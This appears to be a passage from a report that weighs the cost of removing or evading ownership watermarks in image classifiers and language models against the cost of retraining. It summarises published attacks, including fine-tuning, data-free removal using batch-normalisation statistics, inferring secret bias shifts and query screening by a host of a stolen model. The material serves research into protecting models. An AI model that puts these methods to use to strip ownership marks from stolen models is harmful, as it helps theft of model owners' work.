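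The ratio of 9.5 applies to one method, used by an attacker who was short of data, so it may not show that the mark meets the retraining standard. An attacker with the labelled images would have trained a new model instead. The same experiments suggest a way to copy the classifier with less compute. When the attacker used 50,000 unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, the copy was 92.8% accurate, within five points of the original. Li and colleagues don't report how long this took, but 50,000 is about 1.3 times the original number of images, which suggests that the compute needed was much closer to that of ordinary training.

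The reported ratio was similar for piracy, in which an attacker writes a rival mark into a marked model. On a classifier of handwritten digits, piracy took about ten times as much training as building a new model from scratch, even when the attacker had all the original data. This result rules out piracy as a way to save compute, but an attacker who can retrain still never needs more compute than retraining takes.

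### Alterations that need no training

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* describes an attack with a removal ratio close to zero. The attacker adds internal units whose effects cancel out, or splits one unit into several that together have the same effect. The network produces exactly the same outputs as before, so it loses no capability. The attacker needs no images, no training and no knowledge of the mark.

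The attack defeated the published tests of nine schemes that read marks from a network's weights or internal values. These tests require a certain number of weights in certain places, so most of them could not run on the altered networks. After the researchers added a step that trimmed each layer back to the expected size, one scheme's test worked, but the messages read from the other eight were still close to random. In most cases, adding less than 5% more units was enough. The thief needs slightly more compute to run the altered model, because 5% more units in every layer means about 10% more weights between layers (1.05² ≈ 1.10).

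An owner who knows how the attack works can find the extra units and merge them, but the message stays unreadable because the attacker has also rescaled the weights. If the owner has kept the original marked model, they can compare the two files to recover the order and scale of the weights, then read the mark again. The attack is therefore closer to evasion than to removal. It defeats the published tests with almost no compute, but fails against an owner with a better test and the original file. Unlike a new watermark, a better test also works on copies that have already been stolen.

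Lukas and colleagues found a similar weakness in DeepSigns, one of these nine schemes, which reads its mark from the network's internal values. Renumbering the internal units was enough to defeat the scheme.

### A newer scheme

ChainMarks, a scheme by Choi and colleagues, uses secret inputs that look like random noise, so fine-tuning on ordinary photographs should disturb the mark less. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against one forgery attack and 16 removal attacks, including fine-tuning, deleting weights and several ways of copying the model. They report that only transfer learning defeated it, and say that no existing scheme withstands either transfer learning or distillation.

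In these tests, an attack could reduce the model's accuracy by up to a tenth, a looser limit than the five-point one. Even so, many attacks exceeded it. On CIFAR-10, the attacks reduced average accuracy from 91.5% to 78%.

It is less clear how much of the mark survived. Choi and colleagues report that attacked CIFAR-10 models still gave 67% of the arranged answers on average. But they also report that, for the attacks that failed, the probability that the remaining matches were a coincidence was never below one in 100 million. According to their table for CIFAR-10, that would mean only 12 or 13 matches in 100, which is hard to reconcile with 67%. If the lower figure is right, nearly all the attacks would have brought the mark below the threshold of 28 matches recommended earlier.

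Training took two hours on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues don't report how long the attacks took, so their tests don't show how removal time compares with training time.

### What can a $43 model show?

Tests on models that take little compute to train are good at exposing weak marks. If a method removes a mark in 8% of the training time, that mark falls far short of the retraining standard on that model. The measured figure is only an upper limit on R, and a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one.

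The dollar amounts are a poor measure of deterrence because they exclude labour. Transfer learning saved $33 of computing, enough to pay an engineer earning $50 an hour for about 40 minutes. Setting up the attack would probably take longer, so including labour could raise the ratio from 0.23 for compute alone to above 1. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a few days of work would hardly affect the ratio.

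An owner also can't simply apply the compute ratio of 0.23 to a much larger model. The middle estimate for a frontier model's final training run was $260 million, about six million times the cost of the ImageNet classifier. Multiplying that by 0.23 gives $60 million, but the ratio came from a particular public model, a large stock of suitable photographs and a classifier with a thousand possible answers. A different starting model or training method could change the ratio greatly, and it may also change with model size.

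The limit on capability loss is just as hard to apply to frontier models, because a small drop could erase most of a stolen model's lead over open-weight models.

Attacks that leave the model's answers unchanged carry over best to expensive models, because the compute they need depends on the number of weights, not on how long the owner trained the model. If renumbering or adding units defeats a test on a $43 classifier, an expensive model will have the same weakness if its owner reads the mark the same way. Owners can use cheap models to reject a weak mark, but they need tests on much larger models before relying on a mark that passes.

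## Is training data scarcer than compute for the attacker?

Anyone can rent computing power, but the owner's training data may not be for sale. If removing a mark required most of that data, even a classifier that costs $43 to train could be well protected.

*REFIT* studies attackers who are short of training data, since an attacker with all the data could simply train a model. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* that much of the work a thief saves is preparing data. They cite a survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sells data preparation, in which data scientists spent around 80% of their time preparing and managing data.

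Suppose a company trained a classifier on 50,000 medical scans that doctors labelled for $20 each. The data cost $1 million and the compute perhaps $50, so the removal ratio in money is almost equal to the share of the scans needed for removal. Removing the mark costs about $300,000 if it takes 30% of the scans, and about $20,000 if it takes 2%.

### How little data removal needs

Fine-tuning left the trigger-set watermarks of Adi and colleagues largely intact. *REFIT* attributes this to their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and was 100 times smaller in fine-tuning than in the original training. Larger steps erase the watermark, but they also reduce the network's accuracy on its task when only a few images are available for training. With 20% of the images in CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about five points.

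*REFIT* reduces this loss in two ways. The first is to hold back changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary images, by adding a penalty to the training error:

E(θ) = E₀(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight in the stolen model, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ is an estimate, made from the attacker's own images, of how much that weight matters. The second is to download public images, label them with the stolen model, and add them to the training data. With 20% of CIFAR-10 and public images, the attack removed all four kinds of mark tested while lowering accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A network trained from scratch on the same 20% reached 87.4%, about six points below the marked models. On a harder task, with 500 classes of small ImageNet pictures, the attack needed half the training images to come within a point of the marked model's accuracy.

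Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, did not use the public images. Their method, WILD, covers random rectangles of each image with noise and trains the network to recognise the picture. It also trains the network to represent the damaged and undamaged versions similarly, which weakens its response to a logo or pattern in one place. Using 20% of the data, WILD removed three kinds of mark with an average loss of 0.3 points on handwritten digits and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

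WILD became unreliable at removing watermarks when it had only 10% of CIFAR-10 to work with. Against a mark triggered by a small square in the corner of the image, one variant left 97% of the watermark's planted answers in place and another left 48%. The third removed the mark but lowered accuracy by five points. A thief who doesn't have the secret inputs can't tell which variant worked, so a shortage of data may deter a cautious thief even when removal is possible.

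The attack in *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) needed far fewer images because it first reconstructed the trigger. It searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign any image to a given class. It then finds the internal units that respond strongly to this change, sets their incoming weights to zero, and retrains the network on correctly labelled images, some with the reconstructed trigger added. Against three common marks, this took 0.6% of the training images, or a few dozen per class. The mark of Adi and colleagues was harder to remove and took 10.8%, because its trigger set consists of 100 unrelated pictures with different labels.

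*Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to ten schemes, using an attack that doesn't depend on knowing which scheme the owner used. The attack generates images that the network confidently assigns to each class. Some resemble ordinary training images and others resemble the owner's secret inputs. The attack separates the two groups by the internal units they activate, then trains the network to label the second group differently. If the owner gave all the secret inputs the same label, as in five of the ten schemes, the first group can replace real training data, so the attacker doesn't need to supply any images.

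The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Attack | Share of the training images used | Marks removed | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REFIT* | 20%, plus public images | 4 of 4 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| WILD | 20% | 3 of 3 | 0.2 to 3.2 |
| Laundering, three common marks | 0.6% | 3 of 3 | 2.6 to 4.9 |
| Laundering, Adi and colleagues' mark | 10.8% | both versions | 3.3 and 7.1 |
| Neural Dehydration | 2% | 10 of 10 | 0.7 to 7.9 |
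| Neural Dehydration | none | 5 of 5 | 3.3 to 5.5 |

The attacks that use the least data tend to reduce accuracy more. Lu and colleagues count a removal as successful if the model keeps 90% of its accuracy. Under the five-point limit used earlier, their attack with 2% of the data would have removed the marks of eight schemes instead of ten.

Two of those eight had done well in earlier tests. Defeating the piracy-resistant scheme of Li and colleagues by copying had taken 9.5 times the training time, but this attack defeated it using 1,000 labelled images, with a loss of 1.9 points. No alteration had removed the scheme by Jia and colleagues from an ImageNet model, but this attack removed it on CIFAR-10 with a loss of 0.7 points. That doesn't show the attack would work on ImageNet, because generating images for a thousand classes takes much more work than for ten.

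Aiken and colleagues object to judging these attacks by a fixed accuracy limit. They consider a stripped model useless only if it performs worse than one the thief could train on the same small dataset. This is the right comparison for a thief who has no other way to get the model. Someone who could train only a 50% accurate classifier would gladly accept a stolen one whose accuracy fell from 92% to 85% when the mark was removed, but a competitor who already has a good model would not.

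### How the weights replace the data

The correct labels were the easiest part of the training data to replace. Shafieinejad and colleagues removed three kinds of mark using only images that the marked model had labelled. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who started from the stolen weights needed between 11% and 29% of the original training time. They describe the images as public, but these came from the other half of the same dataset. The test therefore shows that an attacker can do without the correct labels, but it doesn't show that an attacker can do without suitable images.

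One version of persistency limits the attacker's access to correct labels instead of the attacker's time. An attacker who labels the data with the stolen model needs no access to correct labels, while the same procedure applied to random weights would only teach the network its own random answers. The mark therefore isn't persistent under this version.

*REFIT* went further by using images from other collections. Its attackers had no labelled data of their own, and removing the marks lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the mark, and by five to ten points on the 500-class task. Lu and colleagues used only 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100 against models trained on CIFAR-10. They reported removing every mark except that of Adi and colleagues, nine of ten in all, though one removal lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

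An attacker can generate images without any real ones because many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values passing through them and store the average and spread of those values over the training data. The model file therefore includes a statistical summary of data that the owner kept private. The attacker starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the values inside the network match the summary and the network gives the desired label.

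*On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2026) uses this against marks for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Every participant already has the weights, so a mark may be the main safeguard against a participant who resells them. The two schemes tested write the mark into the scaling numbers of the batch normalisation layers. The attack replaces those numbers with values computed from the stored statistics, then tunes these layers on 1,600 generated images. Afterwards, 49 to 52% of the mark's bits were correct, about what random guessing would give, and the models had lost 1.2 to 2.0 points of accuracy.

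When the participants held very different mixtures of images, a participant's own data could be worse than none, because tuning on it gave unpredictable results while the generated images still worked adequately. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González recommend tying the mark closely to the model's main task, so that the mark can't be removed without damaging performance.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much less data attackers need when they have the weights. With 2% of CIFAR-10, attackers who trained a new network on the marked model's answers got less than 50% accuracy, while those who altered the stolen weights kept 88 to 93%. Even with a third of the data, the new networks reached only 82 to 87%. A shortage of data is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker who can only query the model, but a much smaller one for an attacker who has the weights.

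Owners can resist these attacks, but doing so reduces the model's accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, protected some marks but cut accuracy by about 40%. Adding 200 decoy inputs with the same label made the attack misidentify the type of mark and lowered accuracy by only about three points. An attacker who suspects decoys could run the attack under both assumptions, but would find it hard to know which result to keep without the secret inputs.

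### What changes for language models?

Language models don't normally contain batch normalisation layers, but a thief doesn't need them to generate data, because the model can write the training text itself. The thief can ask it thousands of ordinary questions and fine-tune it on the answers. The watermark's arranged replies appear only in response to secret inputs, so ordinary answers should rarely contain them.

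An attacker can need very little data. *MEraser* (2025) reports erasing fingerprints from language models with fewer than 1,000 samples in total. If each sample had 1,000 tokens, that would be less than a million tokens, or under 0.005% of the 20 billion used to train the one-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

Someone who retrains the model has a much bigger data problem. Public text covers much of the first stage of training, and competitors can collect most of it too. *SenseAI* (2026) argues that developers have used up most of the good public text and that the advantage now lies in private, specialised data that others can't reproduce. The paper presents its own financial dataset, which creates an incentive to stress the value of such data. Even if the argument is right, competitors can still train on the public text that developers have already used.

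Human feedback is easier to replace than many people assume, at least for simple tasks. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters on comparisons between pairs of answers. They estimate that each comparison costs about $1.30 from a person and one or two cents from a language model. For helpfulness, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the possible improvement. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. For summaries, human data did not match synthetic data at any budget tested.

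The synthetic data stopped helping early, probably because a single small model had generated all of it. A thief with a stolen frontier model could generate much better data. Data that requires expensive expert work is a harder case, which the study didn't test. But a thief who has the weights doesn't have to buy that work again. The thief only has to repair whatever removing the watermark damaged, and can do so by training on the original model's outputs.

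Reinforcement-learning environments are probably harder to rebuild, because the weights contain what the model learned from the tasks but not the programs that check the results. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites work in which auditors detected traces of particular training prompts in models trained with reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that a thief could reconstruct the environments, because recognising a known prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. If removing the watermark weakened a skill learned in those environments, the thief could record the original model's successful attempts and train the stripped copy on them. That should restore much of the skill, but the thief would still lack the environments for training a successor.

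Licensed data raises the cost of retraining in the same way. A competitor can often buy a similar licence, unless the first buyer has exclusive rights. A thief who strips a mark doesn't need to license the original collection, because the model has already learned from it.

Private data therefore tends to widen the gap between the cost of retraining and the cost of removal. It raises the replacement cost A, which makes theft more attractive, but adds little to the removal cost R.

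### Where data still binds

Specialised models are the most likely exception. Public photographs can help repair a classifier of animals and vehicles, but they would be a poor substitute for tissue samples or vibration readings from a turbine. Lu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a completely different kind of data can make a model forget its task. If a removal method needs some real examples, an outsider who has none may have to accept a large loss of accuracy, but another hospital with 1,000 suitable scans would not.

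Even a thief who can strip the mark without data needs some to test the result. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 864 examples.

In the earlier example, 864 labelled scans would cost about $17,000, or 1.7% of the cost of the training data. The thief could avoid the doctors' fees by comparing the stripped model's answers with those of the original file, but would still need real scans. For a rare disease, the thief would need hundreds of patients who have it, and might not find them at any price. Generated images can't replace real scans because they show only what the model already associates with the disease.

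This protects the owner mainly against outsiders who need to know how well the stripped model works. It offers less protection against insiders, such as a hospital that took part in the training and can test the model on its own patients. That hospital may be unable to retrain the model without the other hospitals' records, so A is practically unlimited and the gain from stealing is the model's full value, V. If the model is worth $3 million to the hospital, having to spend $20,000 on data and a few weeks of an engineer's time to remove the mark will hardly discourage it. The owner would have to rely on contracts, access logs and the risk of punishment.

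## Are marks in language models harder to remove?

A language model's answer contains hundreds of word choices, so an owner can spread a mark over all of them instead of relying on a list of secret pictures. Some of these newer marks survive ordinary fine-tuning very well, but that training, such as teaching the model to write code, damages a mark only by accident. A thief who tries to remove the mark may erase it much faster, so only deliberate removal shows how large the removal cost R is. A thief who runs the model on a server may not need to remove the mark at all, because hiding it from the owner's test takes almost no training.

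### A mark with a proof

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* describes a mark and proves, under certain assumptions, that nobody can remove it without damaging the model. The mark sits in the model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A higher score makes the token more likely to come next. Each score includes a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the preceding text. For each token i, the owner draws a random shift Δᵢ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, adds it to the bias, and keeps the list of shifts secret. A shift of +0.5 makes a token's odds about 1.65 times as high.

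To check a model file, the owner subtracts the original biases bᵢ from the suspect's biases zᵢ and computes the inner product

S = Σ (zᵢ − bᵢ) Δᵢ, summed over all n tokens.

In an intact copy, zᵢ − bᵢ is Δᵢ, so S is a sum of squares equal to about nε². In a model unrelated to the mark, positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

With 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.5, an intact copy scores about 12,500. If an attacker adds random noise of the same size as the shifts, the noise is as likely to raise S as to lower it, so it typically changes the score by only ε²√n, or about 56. The noise would have to be √n, or about 224, times as large to typically change the score by 12,500. An attacker who knew the shifts could subtract them, which takes a change no larger than the owner's.

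By the theorem, embedding the mark moves the list of biases a distance of about ε√n, while removing it requires moving the list a distance of order εn/√(log n). Ignoring constants, the removal distance is larger by a factor of √(n/log n), which is around 60 for 50,000 tokens.

The proof assumes that the attacker has no information about which way the owner shifted each bias. Formally, to an attacker who has seen the marked biases, the original ones are normally distributed around them with standard deviation ε. The proof doesn't limit how much the attacker can compute, so the theorem gives no removal cost in FLOP.

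The owner can also test text for the mark by adding up the secret shifts of the distinct tokens in a response. The total tends to be positive because the marked model favours tokens with positive shifts. The researchers tried this on OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two open-weight models from Meta with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, using stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the test caught at least 80% of the smaller model's marked responses, at false alarm rates of up to 5%. Another language model graded the text's quality out of 100, and unmarked text averaged about 60.

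The researchers then attacked OPT-6.7B by adding random noise to its biases. Noise of the same size as the mark left detection above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as large, quality fell to zero at ε = 1, but the test still detected the mark in at least half of the responses there. Noise five times as large ruined the model. The test also failed, because the output was so repetitive that it had too few different tokens to check.

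### What the proof leaves out

Many language models have no biases in their last layer. The standard software for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models switches them off (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *OpenMarkX*). To use this mark, an owner has to add the biases, and anyone who compares the file with the usual design will see them. Deleting them removes the mark completely and restores the original model. This takes almost no compute, so R is close to zero. The mark suits only models that had such biases from the start, where the shifts can be hidden among values the model needs.

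The proof for the text test covers only attackers who change nothing but the biases. The researchers argue that a successful attack on other weights would also teach the attacker how to change the biases, but they leave the formal extension to future work. The guarantee is also weak for short texts. At ε = 0.3, it is meaningful only for texts with at least about 125 different tokens, and most of the test responses had fewer than 100.

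A thief can also get some of the knowledge that the theorem assumes they lack. An unmarked model predicts each token about as often as the token occurs in ordinary text. If the marked model predicts one 1.65 times too often, the owner has probably shifted its bias by about +0.5. For a token that makes up one in 10,000, ten million tokens of text provide about 1,000 occurrences, enough for the comparison. Running the one-billion-parameter model from the earlier example over that text would take 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than 0.02% of its training compute. This would reveal the shifts for common tokens, which the text test mostly relies on, but not for rare ones. The published experiments tried random noise and random word substitutions, neither of which uses information from ordinary text.

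The theorem also measures damage by how far the biases move, which isn't always a good guide to quality. Adding the same number to every bias can move them any distance without changing the output probabilities. The published test for model files rejects biases that lie too far from the marked ones, so adding a large enough number would defeat it without reducing the model's quality. An owner can fix this by subtracting the average bias from each one before testing.

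### How marks wear under ordinary training

Xue and colleagues avoid the conspicuous biases by training a mark into all of a model's weights. Their method, OpenMark, teaches the model to favour certain tokens according to a secret rule that depends on the preceding ten words. It adjusts the rule during training to make it easier to learn. It also trains the model to resist the weight changes most likely to erase the mark.

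On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the detector flagged 92% of 200-token texts at a false alarm rate of 1%. Fine-tuning the model on mathematics, with no attempt to remove the mark, reduced that share to 43% after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500 steps. The detection rate for the best earlier methods had fallen to 8% by then.

A detection rate of 17% is poor for tracing one essay, but much better for an owner who can collect many texts from a model to identify it. The detector would flag about 17 out of 100 texts from a marked model, compared with about one from an unmarked model. The chance of it flagging 17 or more of the unmarked model's 100 texts is far below one in a trillion.

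*SEAL* puts its mark in facts that the model has already learned. When the model processes "Paris" in a question about capitals, it computes a list of internal values for that word. The owner adjusts the weights so that these values point in one of two secret directions, one for 0 and the other for 1, while the model still answers "France". Someone who fine-tunes the model normally wants it to keep such facts, so they will probably preserve the mark too.

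The tests used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and five kinds of modification: full fine-tuning, fine-tuning small added components, training on a larger model's outputs, storing the weights with fewer digits, and averaging the marked model with a fine-tuned copy. An owner with the model file misread at most 0.95% of the mark's bits. An owner who could see only the model's scores for possible next tokens misread at most 4.1%, after averaging. People make all five modifications for ordinary reasons, so the figures mainly measure how much ordinary modification damages a mark, although the study calls the modifications removal attacks.

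The worst case amounts to about 10 wrong bits in 256. *SEAL* recommends claiming ownership only if every bit matches, and under that rule the owner's claim would fail. The rule is stricter than necessary, because an unrelated model would get about 128 bits wrong and has a negligible chance of getting only 10 wrong. An owner should allow some errors or use an error-correcting code, which *SEAL* also considers.

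A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the owner draws a second, random embedding for every token, keeps these embeddings secret, and trains the model to understand instructions encoded with either set. The owner also trains the model to answer 20 questions about its watermark with a registered marker word, but only when the questions are encoded with the secret embeddings.

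The test still found the marker word every time after ordinary fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight other data sets. Fine-tuning on four tasks in a row did not substantially reduce the model's performance in the secret vocabulary. In image classifiers, larger training steps often erased marks that survived smaller ones. In the language model, the largest steps made performance much worse in both vocabularies, so a thief would gain little from using them.

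*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a way to mark a model that somebody else is training. A developer can improve a model by having it write many answers, paying for an evaluator model to score them, and reinforcing the answers with high scores. On a 100-point scale, the evaluator's owner secretly adds five points when an answer uses a preferred method and subtracts five when it uses the alternative, such as reasoning about angles in geometry instead of calculating with coordinates. The trained model picks up these preferences even though it never sees the evaluator's text. The mark therefore traces a form of distillation rather than a stolen file, but the researchers tested its persistence in the same way.

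With four such preferences, a Qwen model trained on scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the preferred methods 15.4 percentage points more often than a model trained on honest scores. The difference was 15.2 points after 1,024 steps of ordinary instruction training, and it grew to 18.7 points after 1,024 steps of further training on another evaluator's honest scores. Marks in superficial habits faded slightly faster. A Llama model's preference for "Therefore" or "So" in its closing paragraph fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points on one set of mathematics problems and from 64.9 to 58.4 points on another.

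Fine-tuning a language model is usually a weaker test of a mark than the attacks on image classifiers were. Three passes over 15,000 instructions of 200 tokens each use 9 million tokens, or 0.045% of the 20 billion used to train the one-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuning attacks on classifiers used 8 to 43% of the original compute. A language-model mark that survives so little fine-tuning may still be far from meeting the retraining standard.

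### What deliberate removal does

Li and colleagues also tried to erase their mark. In one test, they trained the model on a balanced mixture of problems covering all four pairs of methods. The difference fell from 15.4 to 7.2 points after 2,048 steps. In another, they reversed the secret scoring to penalize the model for using the methods it had learned to prefer. This reduced the difference to 1.8 points after 2,048 steps.

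The difference in points doesn't show whether the owner's test would still work, because the test uses a separate score. Marked models scored at least 6.6 on it, and the highest of 100 unmarked reference models of the same type scored 1.5. If the score fell in proportion to the difference, balanced training would leave about 3 or 4, which is still detectable, and reversed scoring would leave about 1, which is not. Even an intact mark gives fairly weak evidence, because beating all 100 reference models shows only that the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 101. An owner who screened many models would need a much larger reference group.

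Li and colleagues give the amount of training in steps. If each step used as many answers as in the original training, 2,048 steps would involve at most 3.4 billion tokens. The Qwen model uses about three billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Generating the answers, training on them and comparing the model with its earlier version takes roughly ten operations per active parameter per token, so the total is about 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the evaluator. That is slightly less compute than training the one-billion-parameter model from scratch, and it would cost a few hundred dollars.

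However, reversed scoring requires the secret list of preferences, and a thief without the list would first have to find it out. The balanced mixture doesn't require the list, but the thief would need to know which pairs of methods the owner had used. The 1.8 points show that the mark can be erased and that its protection depends on secrecy, but the experiment doesn't measure what it would cost an outsider to get this information and remove the mark.

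Song and colleagues tested two published removal methods without giving the attacker the secret vocabulary. Each method used 500 examples to attack the mark and another 1,000 to repair the model, compared with about 51,500 to embed the mark. One method had little effect. The other, *MEraser*, trains the model on mismatched questions and answers. It severely damaged the model's answers in both vocabularies, and repair on normal data then improved the answers in both together. Further training also sometimes restored a damaged mark in the earlier tests on classifiers.

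These results are encouraging, but both methods were designed for other kinds of mark. Song and colleagues leave open whether a method designed for this scheme could separate the two vocabularies. The secret embeddings were about 19 times as long as ordinary ones, which may be a weakness because an attacker might be able to alter the model to ignore unusually long embeddings. *SEAL* does consider attackers who know how its mark works and what it contains, and reports that verification remains strong.

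None of these five studies states a removal cost that an owner could compare with the cost of retraining.

| Mark | Accidental wear | Deliberate removal | Information about removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* | Not measured | Random noise ruins the text before it hides the mark | Distance moved and quality lost |
| Xue and colleagues | Texts flagged fall from 92% to 17% after 1,500 steps | Rewriting the text, which leaves the model unchanged | None; steps count ordinary training only |
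| *SEAL* | At most 4.1% of bits wrong | Survives attackers who know the method | None |
| Song and colleagues | Marker word found every time | Two general methods fail to separate mark from ability | 1,500 examples, no compute |
| Li and colleagues | 15.4 to 15.2 points after 1,024 steps | Down to 7.2 or 1.8 points after 2,048 steps | Training steps, with inside knowledge |

Marks in language models may well be harder to remove than those in image classifiers, but the evidence mostly shows that they fade slowly. The classifier studies often reported how long a successful attack took or how much data it used. The owner of a language model can say that a mark survived certain treatments, but not what share of the training cost a thief would have to spend to remove it.

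### Evasion costs almost no training

In evasion tests by Nasery and colleagues, a thief hosting the stolen model made 65 to 100% of the owner's secret queries fail, depending on which of ten schemes the owner had used. The thief knew how each scheme worked but not the owner's secrets, and had no other model of equal quality to answer with. The models usually kept at least 90% of their average score on four benchmarks of instruction-following, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

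The attacks exploit general weaknesses. Some secret queries look nothing like a customer's question, so the host can refuse them. Models also tend to give memorised answers with unusual confidence, which lets the host intervene in those answers and leave most others alone. If the mark is a statistical pattern, traces of it can appear in ordinary answers and help the host learn it.

The host does all of this while the stolen model is answering queries, without changing its weights. Suppose the host screens every query with a small model of one billion parameters. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so screening a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.002% of the compute used to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model, or about $5,000 at the price used earlier. The cost of screening grows with the number of customers, not with the cost of training, so a model that cost more to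 train is no better protected.

This limits what a standard based on retraining cost can guarantee. An owner might have a mark that costs $260 million to strip, as much as a new training run, and still be unable to prove its presence in court because the host spent $5,000 on screening. For a model behind a server, the relevant figure is the cost of defeating the test the owner can run. The removal cost matters only if the owner obtains the model file.

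Evasion is less complete than the success rates suggest, because the rates count single queries. The 65% figure comes from a scheme that trains the model to favour secret word combinations when answering medical questions. Nasery and colleagues set the test so that an unmarked model would pass a query less than 1% of the time. If 65 of 100 queries fail, 35 still pass, whereas an unmarked model would pass about one. An owner looking at all 100 together would easily identify the model. To prevent this, the host would have to guess that medicine was the chosen subject and refuse to answer medical questions, which would also drive away customers.

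Some of the higher evasion rates also depend on how strictly the owner compares answers. Against the Chain & Hash scheme, evasion succeeded every time if the arranged word had to come first in the reply, but 95% of the time if the word could appear anywhere. An owner who asks 128 secret questions would then still get about six matches. If an unrelated model would produce each arranged word one time in 1,000, the chance of six or more accidental matches is about one in 200 million. Against another scheme, FPEdit, the evasion rate falls from 100% to about 90% under a looser comparison. Owners can therefore recover some of their evidence by asking more questions and accepting partial answers, provided they first measure how unrelated models respond.

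The marks that survived best are the hardest to check from outside. To check a mark made with Song and colleagues' method, the owner has to feed secret embeddings directly into the model, which a normal customer interface doesn't allow. The owner can check a *SEAL* mark through an interface, but only if the host reveals the scores of possible next tokens, which a thief has no reason to do.

The owner can detect marks in ordinary text without such access and without secret questions that a host could screen out, but the host can still rewrite the text. When Xue and colleagues had a nine-billion-parameter model paraphrase OpenMark's output, the share of texts flagged at a 1% false alarm rate fell to 32% after one round and 17% after three. As before, 17% is more than enough if the owner can collect 100 texts. A host who wants to lower the share further has to keep rewriting, and every customer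 then receives the prose of a nine-billion-parameter model instead of the stolen model's.

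## Does removal get cheaper, relative to training, as models grow?

A larger model costs more to alter because each training step adjusts more weights, but developers also train larger models on more text. If a thief needs about the same amount of further training to remove the mark at every size, then the larger the model, the smaller the cost of removal as a fraction of the cost of retraining.

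### The removal ratio

Suppose a developer trained a model with N parameters on D tokens, and a thief strips the mark by training all the weights on D_r more tokens. The formula for training compute then gives

removal ratio = (6 × N × D_r) / (6 × N × D) = D_r / D.

The number of parameters cancels out, as it did in the earlier one-billion-parameter example. This also holds for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the thief goes through the same data several times, D_r includes every pass.

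Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text takes 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $16 million at $260 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. The thief's costs would be as follows.

| Further training | Compute, in FLOP | Removal ratio | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
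| 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7 in a million | $110 |
| 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 67 in a million | $1,100 |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | $110,000 |

All three token counts are assumptions. In the first two rows, an engineer's time would probably cost more than the computing, but even a month of work at $20,000 is only 0.1% of $16 million.

A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model ten times as large then gets ten times as much text and takes 100 times as much compute to train. If D_r stays the same, removal takes ten times as much compute, so the ratio of removal compute to training compute falls to a tenth. If D_r grows in proportion to N^k, the ratio changes in proportion to N^(k−1), so it falls with model size if k is below 1, stays level if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1.

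### Does a larger model need more removal training?

The most direct evidence suggests that k is close to zero. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) taught Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to give unusual but sensible replies to secret prompts, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. About half of the taught replies survived at every size when there were 8,192 secret prompts, and more survived in the smaller models when there were 1,024. The same fine-tuning therefore damaged the marks in the larger models at least as much as those in the smaller ones.

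These tests measured how much the mark faded, and thousands of surviving replies are far more than an owner needs. D_r is hard to estimate from them because survival fell almost logarithmically with the number of fine-tuning examples. If 90% of the arranged replies survive a million tokens and every tenfold increase in training removes another 15 points, it takes about 16 billion tokens to reduce survival to 27%. At 30 points per tenfold increase, it takes about 130 million, so doubling the rate of fading cuts D_r more than a hundredfold.

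A watermark's fading can also level off. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the share of detectable texts from two marked models fell to 60% and 66% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, with most of the drop in the first 500. A thief who extrapolated from the early steps would greatly underestimate how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the mark.

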